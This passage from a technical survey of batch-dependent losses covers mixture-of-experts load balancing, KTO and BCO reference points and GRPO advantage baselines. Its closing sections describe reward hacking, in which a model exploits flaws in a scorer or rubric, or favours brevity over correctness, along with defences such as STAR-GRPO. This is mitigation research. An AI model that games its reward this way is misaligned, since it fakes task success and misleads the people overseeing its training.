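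Balancing is harder when each token uses a very small share of the experts. Microsoft's *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 96 experts per layer and one active per token. Training used the global loss, yet in the lowest layer some experts received almost no tokens while the busiest received about three times its fair share. The loss was nevertheless close to 1. If every $P_i$ equals 1/N, the loss is 1 however uneven the $f_i$ are. A router can approach this by giving all experts nearly equal probabilities, while small differences still determine which one it picks.

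Adding biases worsened the imbalance, and one expert ended up with almost half of all tokens. The developers instead activated between two and eight experts per token in the first eight layers for most of training. *ID Balancing* (2026) also reports a large early spike in imbalance when very sparse models use DeepSeek's bias method.

### Keeping the loss during preference tuning

After pretraining, developers often tune a model on judgments of which responses are better. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* guide, which covers a widely used tool for this tuning, recommends adding the load-balancing loss for mixture-of-experts models. The loss has a default weight of 0.001.

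Evidence is mixed on whether the load-balancing loss helps during fine-tuning. For *OLMoE*, leaving it out raised the average score from 52.8 to 54.0 after supervised fine-tuning and from 57.1 to 57.7 after preference tuning, and the experts stayed about as balanced as before. But in *Dynamic Data Mixing Maximizes Instruction Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), removing the loss made experts more specialized and lowered performance. The router's weights were frozen there, so the loss could change routing only by changing the router's inputs.

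Neither experiment varied the size of the microbatch. The closest evidence comes from pretraining, where Qiu and colleagues switched from balancing over 512 sequences to balancing over 2 halfway through training. Final perplexity was 7.373, compared with 7.199 without the switch and 7.383 with 2 sequences throughout, so the switch removed almost all the benefit of global balancing. Switching from 2 sequences to 512 recovered only part of that benefit, even when done a tenth of the way through training, probably because routing stabilizes early.

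Presumably, a model pretrained with global balancing could lose some of its specialization if preference tuning applied the balancing loss to small microbatches from one domain. *OLMoE* had already used microbatch balancing in pretraining, so its result would not show this effect. The effect could also be negligible, because tuning is much shorter than pretraining and, at a weight of 0.001, the extra penalty in the four-expert example is only 0.003. A direct test would tune the same globally balanced model twice on the same global batches, once with selection counts from each microbatch and once with counts from the whole batch.

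## Preference tuning with KTO

Most methods of preference tuning, which trains a language model on judgments of its responses, measure how far the model has moved from a reference model, a frozen copy made before the tuning began. For a prompt x and a response y, they use the log-ratio

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The log-ratio is positive if the response has become more likely. It adds up over tokens, so long responses can reach large values. If tuning raises the log-probability of each of 700 tokens by only 0.04, the log-ratio is 28.

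### Pairs of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The two responses in a pair affect each other's gradients, but other pairs do not affect them. The loss is therefore separable if each pair counts as one example.

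Even with a separable loss, it can matter which comparisons share an update. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, is an early example. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had people rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then trained a reward model to score the responses in the same order. Nine responses give 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit within a single pass, because the same response could contribute to eight separate updates. Keeping all the comparisons for a prompt together as one batch element stopped the overfitting and required only one forward pass per response.

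With the weights fixed, this grouping does not change the gradient of any comparison. It changes how many updates reuse the same response.

### KTO's loss and reference point

Feedback often comes as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, with nothing to pair it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for such data. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO compares each response's log-ratio with a reference point $z_0$:

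$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default, can compensate for having more responses of one kind than the other.

Ideally, $z_0$ would be the average log-ratio of responses sampled from the current model, which is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model. Sampling is slow, so KTO uses the responses already in the microbatch. It shifts them by one place, so that the first prompt goes with the second response, the second prompt with the third response, and the last prompt with the first response. For a microbatch of m examples, the estimate is

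$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(x_i, y_{i+1})\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 12, −6, 3 and −5, the reference point is 1. Replacing one example changes two of the four pairs, because its prompt is in one pair and its response is in another. Reordering the four examples can also change the reference point by creating different pairs.

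The estimate needs at least two examples. With only one, the shift would pair the prompt with its own response, so any positive log-ratio would be its own reference point.

### Biases in the estimate

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, because it uses dataset responses written for other prompts instead of samples from the model. They avoided pairing each prompt with its own response because people often pick those responses as clear examples of good or bad answers, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. Replacing negative averages with zero reduces the variance but adds an upward bias.

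The estimate can also be too low. The model may learn to make bad responses less likely after any prompt, which lowers the mismatched log-ratios. If developers have already fine-tuned the model on the same good responses, the estimate soon approaches zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting it to zero in that case, which saves a forward pass. Otherwise, they consider the estimate necessary.

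They add that people's own reference points are biased, because people give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged. The analogy fits the theory behind KTO, but it is not evidence that this particular bias improves training.

KTO also simplifies by using one reference point for all the examples in a microbatch, although some prompts leave the model much more room to change than others. Group-relative reinforcement learning avoids this by computing a separate baseline for each prompt from several responses to it.

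### One response, two reference points

The reference point determines how strongly each response affects the update. The derivative of the loss with respect to a response's log-ratio has size

$$\lambda\,\beta\, s\,(1-s), \qquad s = \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$$

where λ is the weight for the response's label. The factor $s(1-s)$ peaks at 0.25 when the log-ratio equals the reference point, and it shrinks in both directions. The label determines whether training raises or lowers the response's probability, but it does not affect this factor. The table gives the factor for β = 0.1.

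| Log-ratio of the response | Reference point 1 | Reference point 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.149 |
| 0 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
| −30 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

A good response with a log-ratio of 30 counts as largely learned when the reference point is 1. If other examples in the microbatch raise the reference point to 15, the response's gradient becomes three times as large, even though neither the response nor the model has changed.

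The same shift cuts the weight of a good response at −30 by almost three-quarters. If the response is mislabeled, ignoring it helps. But the model may still need to learn from it, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO can underfit by ignoring such responses.

KTO does not compute gradients through $z_0$, so in the replacement test from the first section, changing the other examples would change the length of a response's gradient but not its direction. With InfoNCE, both can change. KTO's total update can still change direction, because some responses gain weight relative to others.

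### Why accumulation does not help

If one mismatched log-ratio rises by 28, the reference point moves from 1 to 15 in a microbatch of two, but only from 1 to about 1.9 in a microbatch of 32. In the larger microbatch, the weight of the response with a log-ratio of 30 rises from 0.049 to 0.053.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used batches of 32 and recommend between 8 and 128. Hugging Face's guide to its KTO trainer, part of the TRL library for tuning language models, recommends at least 4 examples per step and an effective batch size of 16 to 128. The effective batch is all the examples whose gradients the software adds up before an update. The guide warns that a large effective batch does not make up for too few examples per step.

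This happens because each microbatch has its own reference point, computed before the gradients are added. Suppose the mismatched log-ratios are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. Without the clamp, the estimated reference point would average 0 at any microbatch size, but with it the average is 5.6 for microbatches of two and 1.4 for microbatches of 32. Adding the gradients from sixteen microbatches of two uses as many mismatched pairs as one microbatch of 32, but the average reference point is still 5.6.

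Because the loss is curved, variation in the reference point between microbatches adds another error. If the reference point is 1 in half the microbatches and 15 in the rest, a response at 30 has an average weight of 0.099, but its weight at the average reference point of 8 would be 0.090.

Because $z_0$ carries no gradient, software could avoid both errors by first processing the mismatched pairs from all microbatches, averaging their log-ratios once, and then computing the losses. The mismatched pairs already need their own forward pass, so this would mainly change the order of the work. Global load balancing pools expert counts for much the same reason.

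### What the reference point contributes

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it treated the two responses in each pair as unrelated examples. To see which parts of the loss mattered, they trained versions of Zephyr-β-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, for one pass over the preference dataset UltraFeedback. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

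| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, β = 0.5 in place of 0.1 | 45.0 | 51.8 |

Fixing KTO's reference point at zero makes the loss separable. This change lowered scores on GSM8K by 4.0 points and on BBH by 3.6, but hardly affected scores on general knowledge and programming. The separable version still beat DPO by 9.5 points on GSM8K, so most of KTO's lead there did not depend on the microbatch.

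The shape of the loss mattered more. With log σ, the gradient no longer shrinks for responses the model gets badly wrong, and the GSM8K score fell by 11.0 points. The best value of β may be different without a reference point, so the ablation may overstate what the reference point adds.

The ablation also doesn't show that the estimate should come from the current microbatch, because no version used a running average or a constant above zero. Either might have worked as well with less noise.

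### How TRL orders a split preference dataset

Many preference datasets pair a good response with a bad one, and TRL automatically splits these pairs into separate rows before KTO training. The order of the rows affects which responses share a reference point. TRL creates the mismatched prompt-response pairs by shifting the responses one place along in the dataset. The trainer now has to read the examples in their stored order (sequential sampling) so that the mismatched pairs stay with the right batch.

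A 2025 version of Hugging Face's code for splitting the pairs processes them in blocks of 1,000 by default. Within each block, all the chosen responses come before the rejected ones. Unless a later step shuffles the rows, a run with batches of 32 would have about 30 batches of chosen responses followed by about 30 of rejected ones. *Data Utilities*, the documentation for a newer release, shows a chosen response in the first row but does not specify the order of the others, so users should check the order before training.

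With this order, KTO would estimate the reference point for good responses from other good responses, and likewise for bad ones. Suppose the mismatched log-ratios average 15 for good responses and −15 for bad ones. A mixed microbatch with equal numbers of each would have a reference point of 0, so a good response at 30 and a bad one at −30 would each have a weight of 0.045. In separate microbatches, the reference point would be 15 for the good responses and, after clamping, still 0 for the bad ones. The good response's weight would rise to 0.149, more than three times that of the bad one.

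These averages are hypothetical, and the effect could be much smaller in practice. Long runs of a single label would also make updates uneven under a separable loss, because training would raise the probability of many responses in a row and then lower the probability of many others.

Alternating the chosen and rejected responses would create a different problem. The two responses to a prompt would be adjacent, so after the shift, half of the "mismatched" pairs would contain a prompt and its own rejected response. The estimate would then fall as the model learned to avoid the rejected responses.

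Splitting the pairs first and then shuffling the rows largely avoids both problems. With sequential sampling, though, each response keeps the same neighbors in every epoch unless the user reshuffles the data. TRL also offers a loss called "apo_zero_unpaired" that does not estimate a reference point and has no such requirements.

### BCO and the mix of labels

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived a different reference point. Their method, BCO, trains the model as a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones, using the reward $R = \beta r$ as its score:

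$$\ell_{\text{BCO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(R - \delta) & \text{if the response is good} \\ -\log \sigma(\delta - R) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

For a good and a bad response to the same prompt, the sum of these two losses is always larger than the DPO loss, so lowering the sum lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The gap between the sum and the DPO loss depends on the error term $e^{-(R_w - \delta)} + e^{R_l - \delta}$, which is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. When responses are unpaired, this midpoint isn't available, so Jung and colleagues set δ halfway between the average rewards of the good and bad responses. In practice, they use a moving average for stability.

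Adding the reference point to the plain classifier loss increased the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred for both models tested, on both preference datasets. BCO beat DPO in two of these four combinations. On one of the datasets, Anthropic-HH, KTO's improvement was only about half of DPO's.

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes standard BCO as averaging all the rewards in a batch together, which makes the reference point drift toward the more common label. The midpoint between the average rewards for each label, by contrast, does not depend on how many responses have each label.

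Suppose good responses have a reward of 2 and bad ones −2. With the reference point at the midpoint, 0, every response has a gradient weight of 0.12. If a batch has three bad responses for every good one, the joint average is −1. Using that average as the reference point lowers the weight of each good response to 0.05 and raises that of each bad one to 0.27, which adds to the influence the bad responses already have by outnumbering the good ones.

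Ma and colleagues correct this by keeping a separate running average for each label and using the midpoint of the two. This also works when a batch contains only one label and so has no midpoint of its own. Their system adapts a model to one user's writing, treating that user's texts as good responses and other users' texts as bad ones. When the user's history was short and there were 1.5 times as many texts from other users, the version without separate averages did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on that history. Separate averages made the results much less sensitive to this ratio. With a long history, the choice of estimate mattered less.

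The correction both separates the labels and smooths the averages over time. Testing a single running average over both labels would show how much smoothing achieves alone.

### Adding batch dependence to pairwise training

Two recent methods make pairwise preference training depend on the batch as well. The first is PORT, which Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, designed for datasets in which some preference labels are wrong. It pools the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch's chosen and rejected responses and ranks them from 0 to 1. It then weights the log-ratios at each token position t by

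$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}$$

where $F_{l,t}$ and $F_{w,t}$ are the ranks of the rejected and chosen tokens at that position. A position gets less weight if the rejected token ranks much higher than the chosen one, which may be a sign of a wrong label.

With the published settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the weight is 1.29 if the rejected token ranks at 0.9 and the chosen one at 0.4. In another batch, the same two probabilities might rank at 0.7 and 0.5, which gives a weight of 1.41. A new batch cannot reverse the order of the two tokens. If their probabilities are fixed, it can therefore change the weight by at most a factor of 1.35, whereas KTO's weights are not limited this tightly.

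Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of batch size with a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic-HH. The win rate, judged by a GPT model, was 39.1% with one pair per batch, 42.8% with 4 and 44.3% with 16. They conclude that pooling tokens from a few pairs is enough for reliable ranks. But a larger batch also averages the gradient over more pairs and can change the number of updates, so better ranks may not explain all of the gain. One could isolate the effect of the ranks by keeping 16 pairs in every update and ranking tokens within groups of 1, 4 or 16 pairs.

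The second method, from *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is for language models that recommend items such as books or music. It shares rejected items among users with similar histories in the same batch. Adding this to an existing preference loss raised the proportion of correct first recommendations from 66.6% to 74.1% on a dataset of book choices and from 64.5% to 68.6% on a music dataset.

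To save computation, the method reuses the log-probability the model already computed for a rejected item under the other user's prompt. One user's loss therefore lowers the probability of the borrowed item for the other user, without measuring how well the item suits the first user, whereas in-batch text retrieval compares each question directly with the borrowed passages. Because of this limitation, Ding and colleagues share items only between the most similar users in the batch, so a small random batch may contain few suitable matches.

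## Group-relative reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces its own training examples. It responds to a prompt, a scorer rates the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be another model or a program that checks an answer or runs code. Training also needs a baseline, because a score of 0.6 can be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Older methods trained a second network to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares their scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

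$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training raises the probability of a response's tokens when its advantage $A_i$ is positive and lowers it when $A_i$ is negative. When scores are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a response's advantage depends only on its own score and how many of the other responses are right.

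| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

With graded scores, the other responses in the group can also change the sign of a response's advantage. A response that scores 0.6 has a positive advantage in a group with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but a negative one in a group with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. KTO's reference point can only change how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability.

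The length of one response can also affect how much the others count in training. The original GRPO averages the loss over each response's own tokens. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes a version that averages the loss over all the tokens in the group, so each token in a given response counts for less if the other responses get longer.

### Groups with equal scores

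If every response in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ responses with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, this probability is 0.8% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 10% or 90%, and 92% at 1% or 99%. Similarly, in refusal training, a harmful prompt stops contributing once the model refuses it every time.

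Mistral's developers drop groups whose answers all succeed or all fail when they assemble a batch, because such groups shrink the gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. Suppose a third of the prompts have a success rate of 1%, a third 10% and a third 50%. With eight answers per group, about 55% of groups have mixed results. If training keeps sampling new prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups, about 5% of the batch comes from the 1% prompts, 35% from the 10% prompts and 60% from the 50% prompts.

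The effect on learning is smaller than those shares suggest. The dropped groups contributed no reward gradient, so refilling the batch makes the expected update larger and less noisy but does not change its direction. It requires generating about 1.8 groups for each one used. Resampling the *same* prompt until it gives a mixed group would change the direction, because it would multiply the influence of prompts solved 1% of the time by 13 and leave that of prompts solved 50% of the time almost unchanged. Dropping groups also matters if the loss penalizes moving away from the reference model, because that penalty applies even when all scores are equal. Mistral's developers removed the penalty.

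They changed the mix of prompts much more before training began. They sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, removed problems that the model never solved or solved too easily, and repeated the process with a stronger model. This filtering and a check for faulty reference answers cut the set from 501,000 problems to 38,000. For programming problems, they also tried giving partial credit for each test passed. Fewer groups then had equal scores, so training discarded only a third as much data, but the final model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They suspect that partial credit sometimes rewards incorrect programs.

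One can also choose the size of each group as the responses come in, instead of discarding groups afterwards. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates why a fixed size is wasteful, since eight responses may be too few to find any correct answer to a hard question and more than an easy one needs. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small group and stops sampling once the answers concentrate on a single one. Otherwise the group grows, up to a maximum. This cut the average number of responses per prompt by 49–70% at about the same accuracy.

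However, responses can agree and still be wrong. Fayyazi and colleagues calibrate the stopping rule on problems with known answers, but they allow an error rate of 65% for a model that can solve only 40% of those problems within the maximum group size. They also drop all groups with equal scores, including those whose responses all agree.

### The baseline in groups with mixed results

The groups that remain are not typical of their prompts. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time and training uses groups of four. About 66% of groups contain no correct response. Any mixed group contains at least one, so its mean score is at least 0.25. Over all mixed groups, the average baseline is

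$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p\,(1-p^{G-1})}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G} = \frac{0.0999}{0.3438} \approx 0.29$$

A correct response therefore faces an average baseline nearly three times the true success rate. Larger groups reduce the difference.

| Group size, at a 10% success rate | Groups with mixed results | Average baseline in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.29 |
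| 8 | 57% | 0.18 |
| 16 | 81% | 0.12 |
| 32 | 97% | 0.10 |

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this bias in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They prove that for right-or-wrong scores, the average baseline in mixed groups is too high when the success rate is below one half and too low when it is above. They conclude that training undervalues correct responses to hard prompts and penalizes wrong responses to easy prompts too little. The theorem covers advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation, but they also show that dividing does not remove the problem.

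The HA-DW correction keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate and compares each group's mean with it. It enlarges positive advantages and shrinks negative ones when the group's mean is below the estimate, and does the reverse when the mean is above it. For example, if the estimate is 0.5 and one of four responses is correct, the correct response's advantage grows by 28% and the wrong ones' shrink by 22%, before a constant rescaling.

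Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO and two of its variants on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average scores rose in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 2.9 points on mathematics and 1.6 to 3.4 on programming. With GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model, the mathematics average rose from 46.5% to 48.7%, and the gain on one benchmark came mainly from its harder problems. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold still gave 47.8% to 48.1%, so most of the improvement did not depend on earlier batches.

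It is less clear whether HA-DW corrects an error. In the example, a correct response in a mixed group gets an average advantage of 0.68, whereas the true success rate would give 0.90. Nearly all of this gap arises because the mean includes the response's own score, which on average multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G, or ¾ here. This factor is the same for hard and easy prompts, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. If training only subtracts the mean, and the average includes groups with equal scores, which contribute zero, the expected gradient for every prompt is exactly ¾ of the true gradient of its success rate.

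Yang and colleagues note that the baseline is unbiased over all groups. If the goal is to maximize the average success rate, the bias among mixed groups does not favor one prompt over another. HA-DW may therefore help by changing the objective, since it gives more weight to rare outcomes: successes on hard prompts and failures on easy ones.

### Dividing by the group, the batch or nothing

GRPO's division by the standard deviation favors some prompts over others. When nearly all responses to a prompt are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages. Zichen Liu and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean.

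How much this matters depends on the group size. With right-or-wrong scores, the expected update for a prompt is the gradient of the model's success rate on that prompt, multiplied by a weight. The table gives this weight relative to the weight for a prompt that the model solves half the time.

| Success rate | Only subtract the mean | Divide by group's deviation, groups of 8 | Divide by group's deviation, very large groups |
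|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.41 | 5.03 |

The distortion is mild in groups of eight because a single success is an eighth of the group, so the standard deviation of a mixed group cannot become very small.

This may be why Mistral's developers saw little effect. They compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch (the responses used for one update), and not dividing. They found no significant difference in test performance or in how fast responses grew longer, and they chose the minibatch version.

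In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for the same choice. Their method trains agents that act over several turns, and they prove that each update improves the model under idealized conditions. Dividing each group by its own standard deviation breaks the proof because the scale then differs from prompt to prompt, whereas dividing the whole batch by one number does not change which update is best. They tested all three options with a 14-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks that require calling software tools.

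| Division | AppWorld | BFCL v4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| By the group's standard deviation | 62.4 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| By the batch's standard deviation | 63.6 | 58.0 | 60.8 |

The half-point difference between group and batch is too small to support the theory. The run without any division did far worse, although the proof covers it too. The overall scale of the advantages may explain this, because Hu and colleagues kept the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and larger advantages reduce its relative weight. Mistral's developers used no such penalty and found division unnecessary. The undivided run's two scores on BFCL v4 are also identical to those of a run that tested a different order of updates, so one pair could be a copying error.

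Dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes each advantage depend on other prompts. Suppose a batch has four groups of four responses, and the first group has one correct response, which scores 0.75 above the group mean. If half the responses in each of the other three groups are correct, that response's final advantage is 1.55. If the responses within each of those three groups all score the same, its advantage is 3.46 when the groups stay in the batch and 1.73 when training drops them first. Two systems that both normalize by batch can therefore make updates of different sizes, depending on whether they drop such groups before or after computing the standard deviation, though the relative weights within the batch are the same.

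When a batch mixes kinds of task, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each kind a different pattern of advantages. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this before training. On physics problems, where 48% of responses were correct, positive and negative advantages were about balanced. On instruction-following tasks, where 16% were correct, most responses had a small negative advantage and a few had a very large positive one.

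Cheng and colleagues decide which advantages to shrink using entropy, a measure of how varied the model's responses to a prompt are. When a group's entropy is low, they halve positive advantages to keep the model from settling further on what it already does. When entropy is high, they cut negative advantages to a fifth. One model trained this way averaged 54.2 over 13 benchmarks, compared with 51.5 and 51.8 under two other methods that control entropy. The cut-offs for low and high entropy follow the average entropy of recent batches, so here too other prompts affect a response's advantage.

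### How many responses per prompt

Larger groups estimate the baseline more accurately, but generating more responses takes more compute. *It Takes Two*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, found that groups of two matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A proof in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) makes this less surprising. It shows that with right-or-wrong scores, and ignoring GRPO's limits on update size, a group's gradient is a weighted average over all pairs of one correct and one wrong response. Each pair raises the correct response's probability and lowers the wrong one's, as in DPO. A group of 16 with eight correct responses contains 64 such pairs, but they reuse the same 16 responses.

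Groups of two also cover eight times as many prompts as groups of 16 for the same number of responses. They avoid Dr. GRPO's objection to dividing by the standard deviation, because every mixed pair has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the division doubles all advantages. However, few pairs are mixed. At a success rate of 10%, only 18% of them are.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) compared five group sizes on a 7-billion-parameter model, using six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. The last column is a calculated example, explained below the table.

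| Responses per prompt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Chance of missing a rare solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 | |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 48% |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 81% |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 84% |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 72% |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 52% |

Pass@1 rose steadily with group size, but pass@256 was lowest at eight, where it fell below its value before training. Plyusov and colleagues explain the dip with rare solutions. A group harms a rare correct solution if its results are mixed, so that it changes the model, but the solution does not appear in it. Training then shifts probability toward the correct responses that did appear. If μ is the chance of any correct response and τ the chance of the rare one, this happens with probability

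$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

The last column uses μ = 50% and τ = 2%. Scores within a small group are often all equal, in which case the group changes nothing, while large groups are more likely to contain the rare solution. The peak's location depends on μ and τ, so the column matches the measured scores only qualitatively, and those scores come from one model.

Their remedy multiplies all of a group's advantages by $(1-\bar r)^{\gamma}$, usually with γ = 0.5, which reduces the influence of groups that are mostly correct. With groups of eight, pass@256 rose from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. A control run of ordinary GRPO, with the learning rate lowered to match the smaller average advantage, reached 69.2 on pass@256 and 37.8 on pass@1. Smaller updates alone could account for about five of the six points gained on pass@256, but less than half of the gain on pass@1.

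### One gamed score harms the rest of the group

When responses share a baseline, one scoring error can distort the training signal for the others. Suppose two responses to a prompt are good and two are bad, and the scorer gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0. If one of the bad responses exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets a 3 instead, the mean rises from 0.5 to 1.25, and the good responses are now below it.

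| Response | Honest score | Advantage | Score with one gamed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | −0.23 |
| Good | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | −0.23 |
| Bad | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Bad, then gamed | 0 | −1.00 | 3 | +1.61 |

Training now makes the good responses less likely, because their advantage turns negative once the gamed score exceeds 2. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation still gives them a negative advantage, −0.25 instead of −0.23. Detecting the gamed response and shrinking its advantage afterwards doesn't help the good responses either, because its score has already raised the mean.

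For this reason, *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each score is before computing the baseline. It scores every response in two ways. If the training score exceeds the second score by more than a threshold, the response's weight falls exponentially with the excess. In the paper's medical experiment, a response whose training score is 0.3 above its second score keeps about 7% of its full weight. If the gamed response in the example had that weight, the weighted mean would be 0.72, and the good responses would again be above it.

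Giving an outlier less weight in the mean and standard deviation only partly removes its effect on the other responses' advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks too. If seven responses in a group of eight score 0 and the eighth is an outlier, ordinary GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.38, however large the outlier is. Giving the outlier a weight of 0.01 changes this to −0.04. STAR-GRPO replaces the mean with an estimate that extreme scores barely affect and caps each advantage at the response's weight, which keeps the effect on the seven below 0.0015 in magnitude.

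If all the responses in a group look equally suspicious, their relative weights are equal and the baseline is unchanged. STAR-GRPO therefore also multiplies each group's advantages by the group's average reliability and skips the group if too little reliable evidence remains. It fits a single scale for the whole minibatch, so scores in one group can still slightly affect advantages in another.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of gaming. In the first, the trained model and the scoring model used different vocabularies, and the system passed token IDs between them without converting them. The scoring model therefore received a different text from the one the trained model had written. Under ordinary GRPO, the flawed score rose from −1.9 to 9.6 and responses soon reached the maximum length. With STAR-GRPO, the score on correctly converted text rose from 3.1 to 4.9.

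That comparison is weak evidence about the weighting, because STAR-GRPO optimized the correct score while the baseline optimized the flawed one. The average reliability also stayed above 0.98, so the weights rarely had much effect.

The second test is fairer. Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions using the same rubric-based score from a language model. STAR-GRPO took its second score from another language model that was not given the rubric. A third model, not used in training, evaluated the results.

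| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Difference between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Credit that the independent judge did not confirm | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The independent score rose by 17% while the training score fell slightly, which is consistent with the model gaming the rubric less. But the training score is still far above the independent one. STAR-GRPO also gave many responses less weight and skipped up to about 11% of groups, so some of the gain could come from weaker optimization, as in the learning-rate control for F-GRPO. It also used a second scorer, and a run that averaged the two scores would show how much the second scorer's information helps by itself.

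Tian and colleagues prove that no test based on the difference between the two scores can detect a response that inflates both equally. If the scorers share a weakness, such as a preference for confident language, a model could therefore exploit it undetected. A large difference does not prove gaming either, since the second scorer may be the one that is wrong. The method also requires two evaluations of every response.

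Adding accurate scores together can produce a misleading training signal. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied models that earn one point for a correct answer and another for a short one. In a group with a long correct response, two short wrong ones and a long wrong one, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the short wrong answers get the same positive advantage as the correct one. Brevity is easier to achieve than correctness, and Li and colleagues prove that GRPO eventually settles on brevity in a simplified setting. Training with exact gradients does too, so summing the rewards causes the problem, not the group baseline.

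Giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct fixes this, changing the totals to 1, 0, 0 and 0. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter model reached a pass@4 of 58.1%, compared with 22.0% for the simple sum, and its responses were 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone.

### Rewarding the whole set

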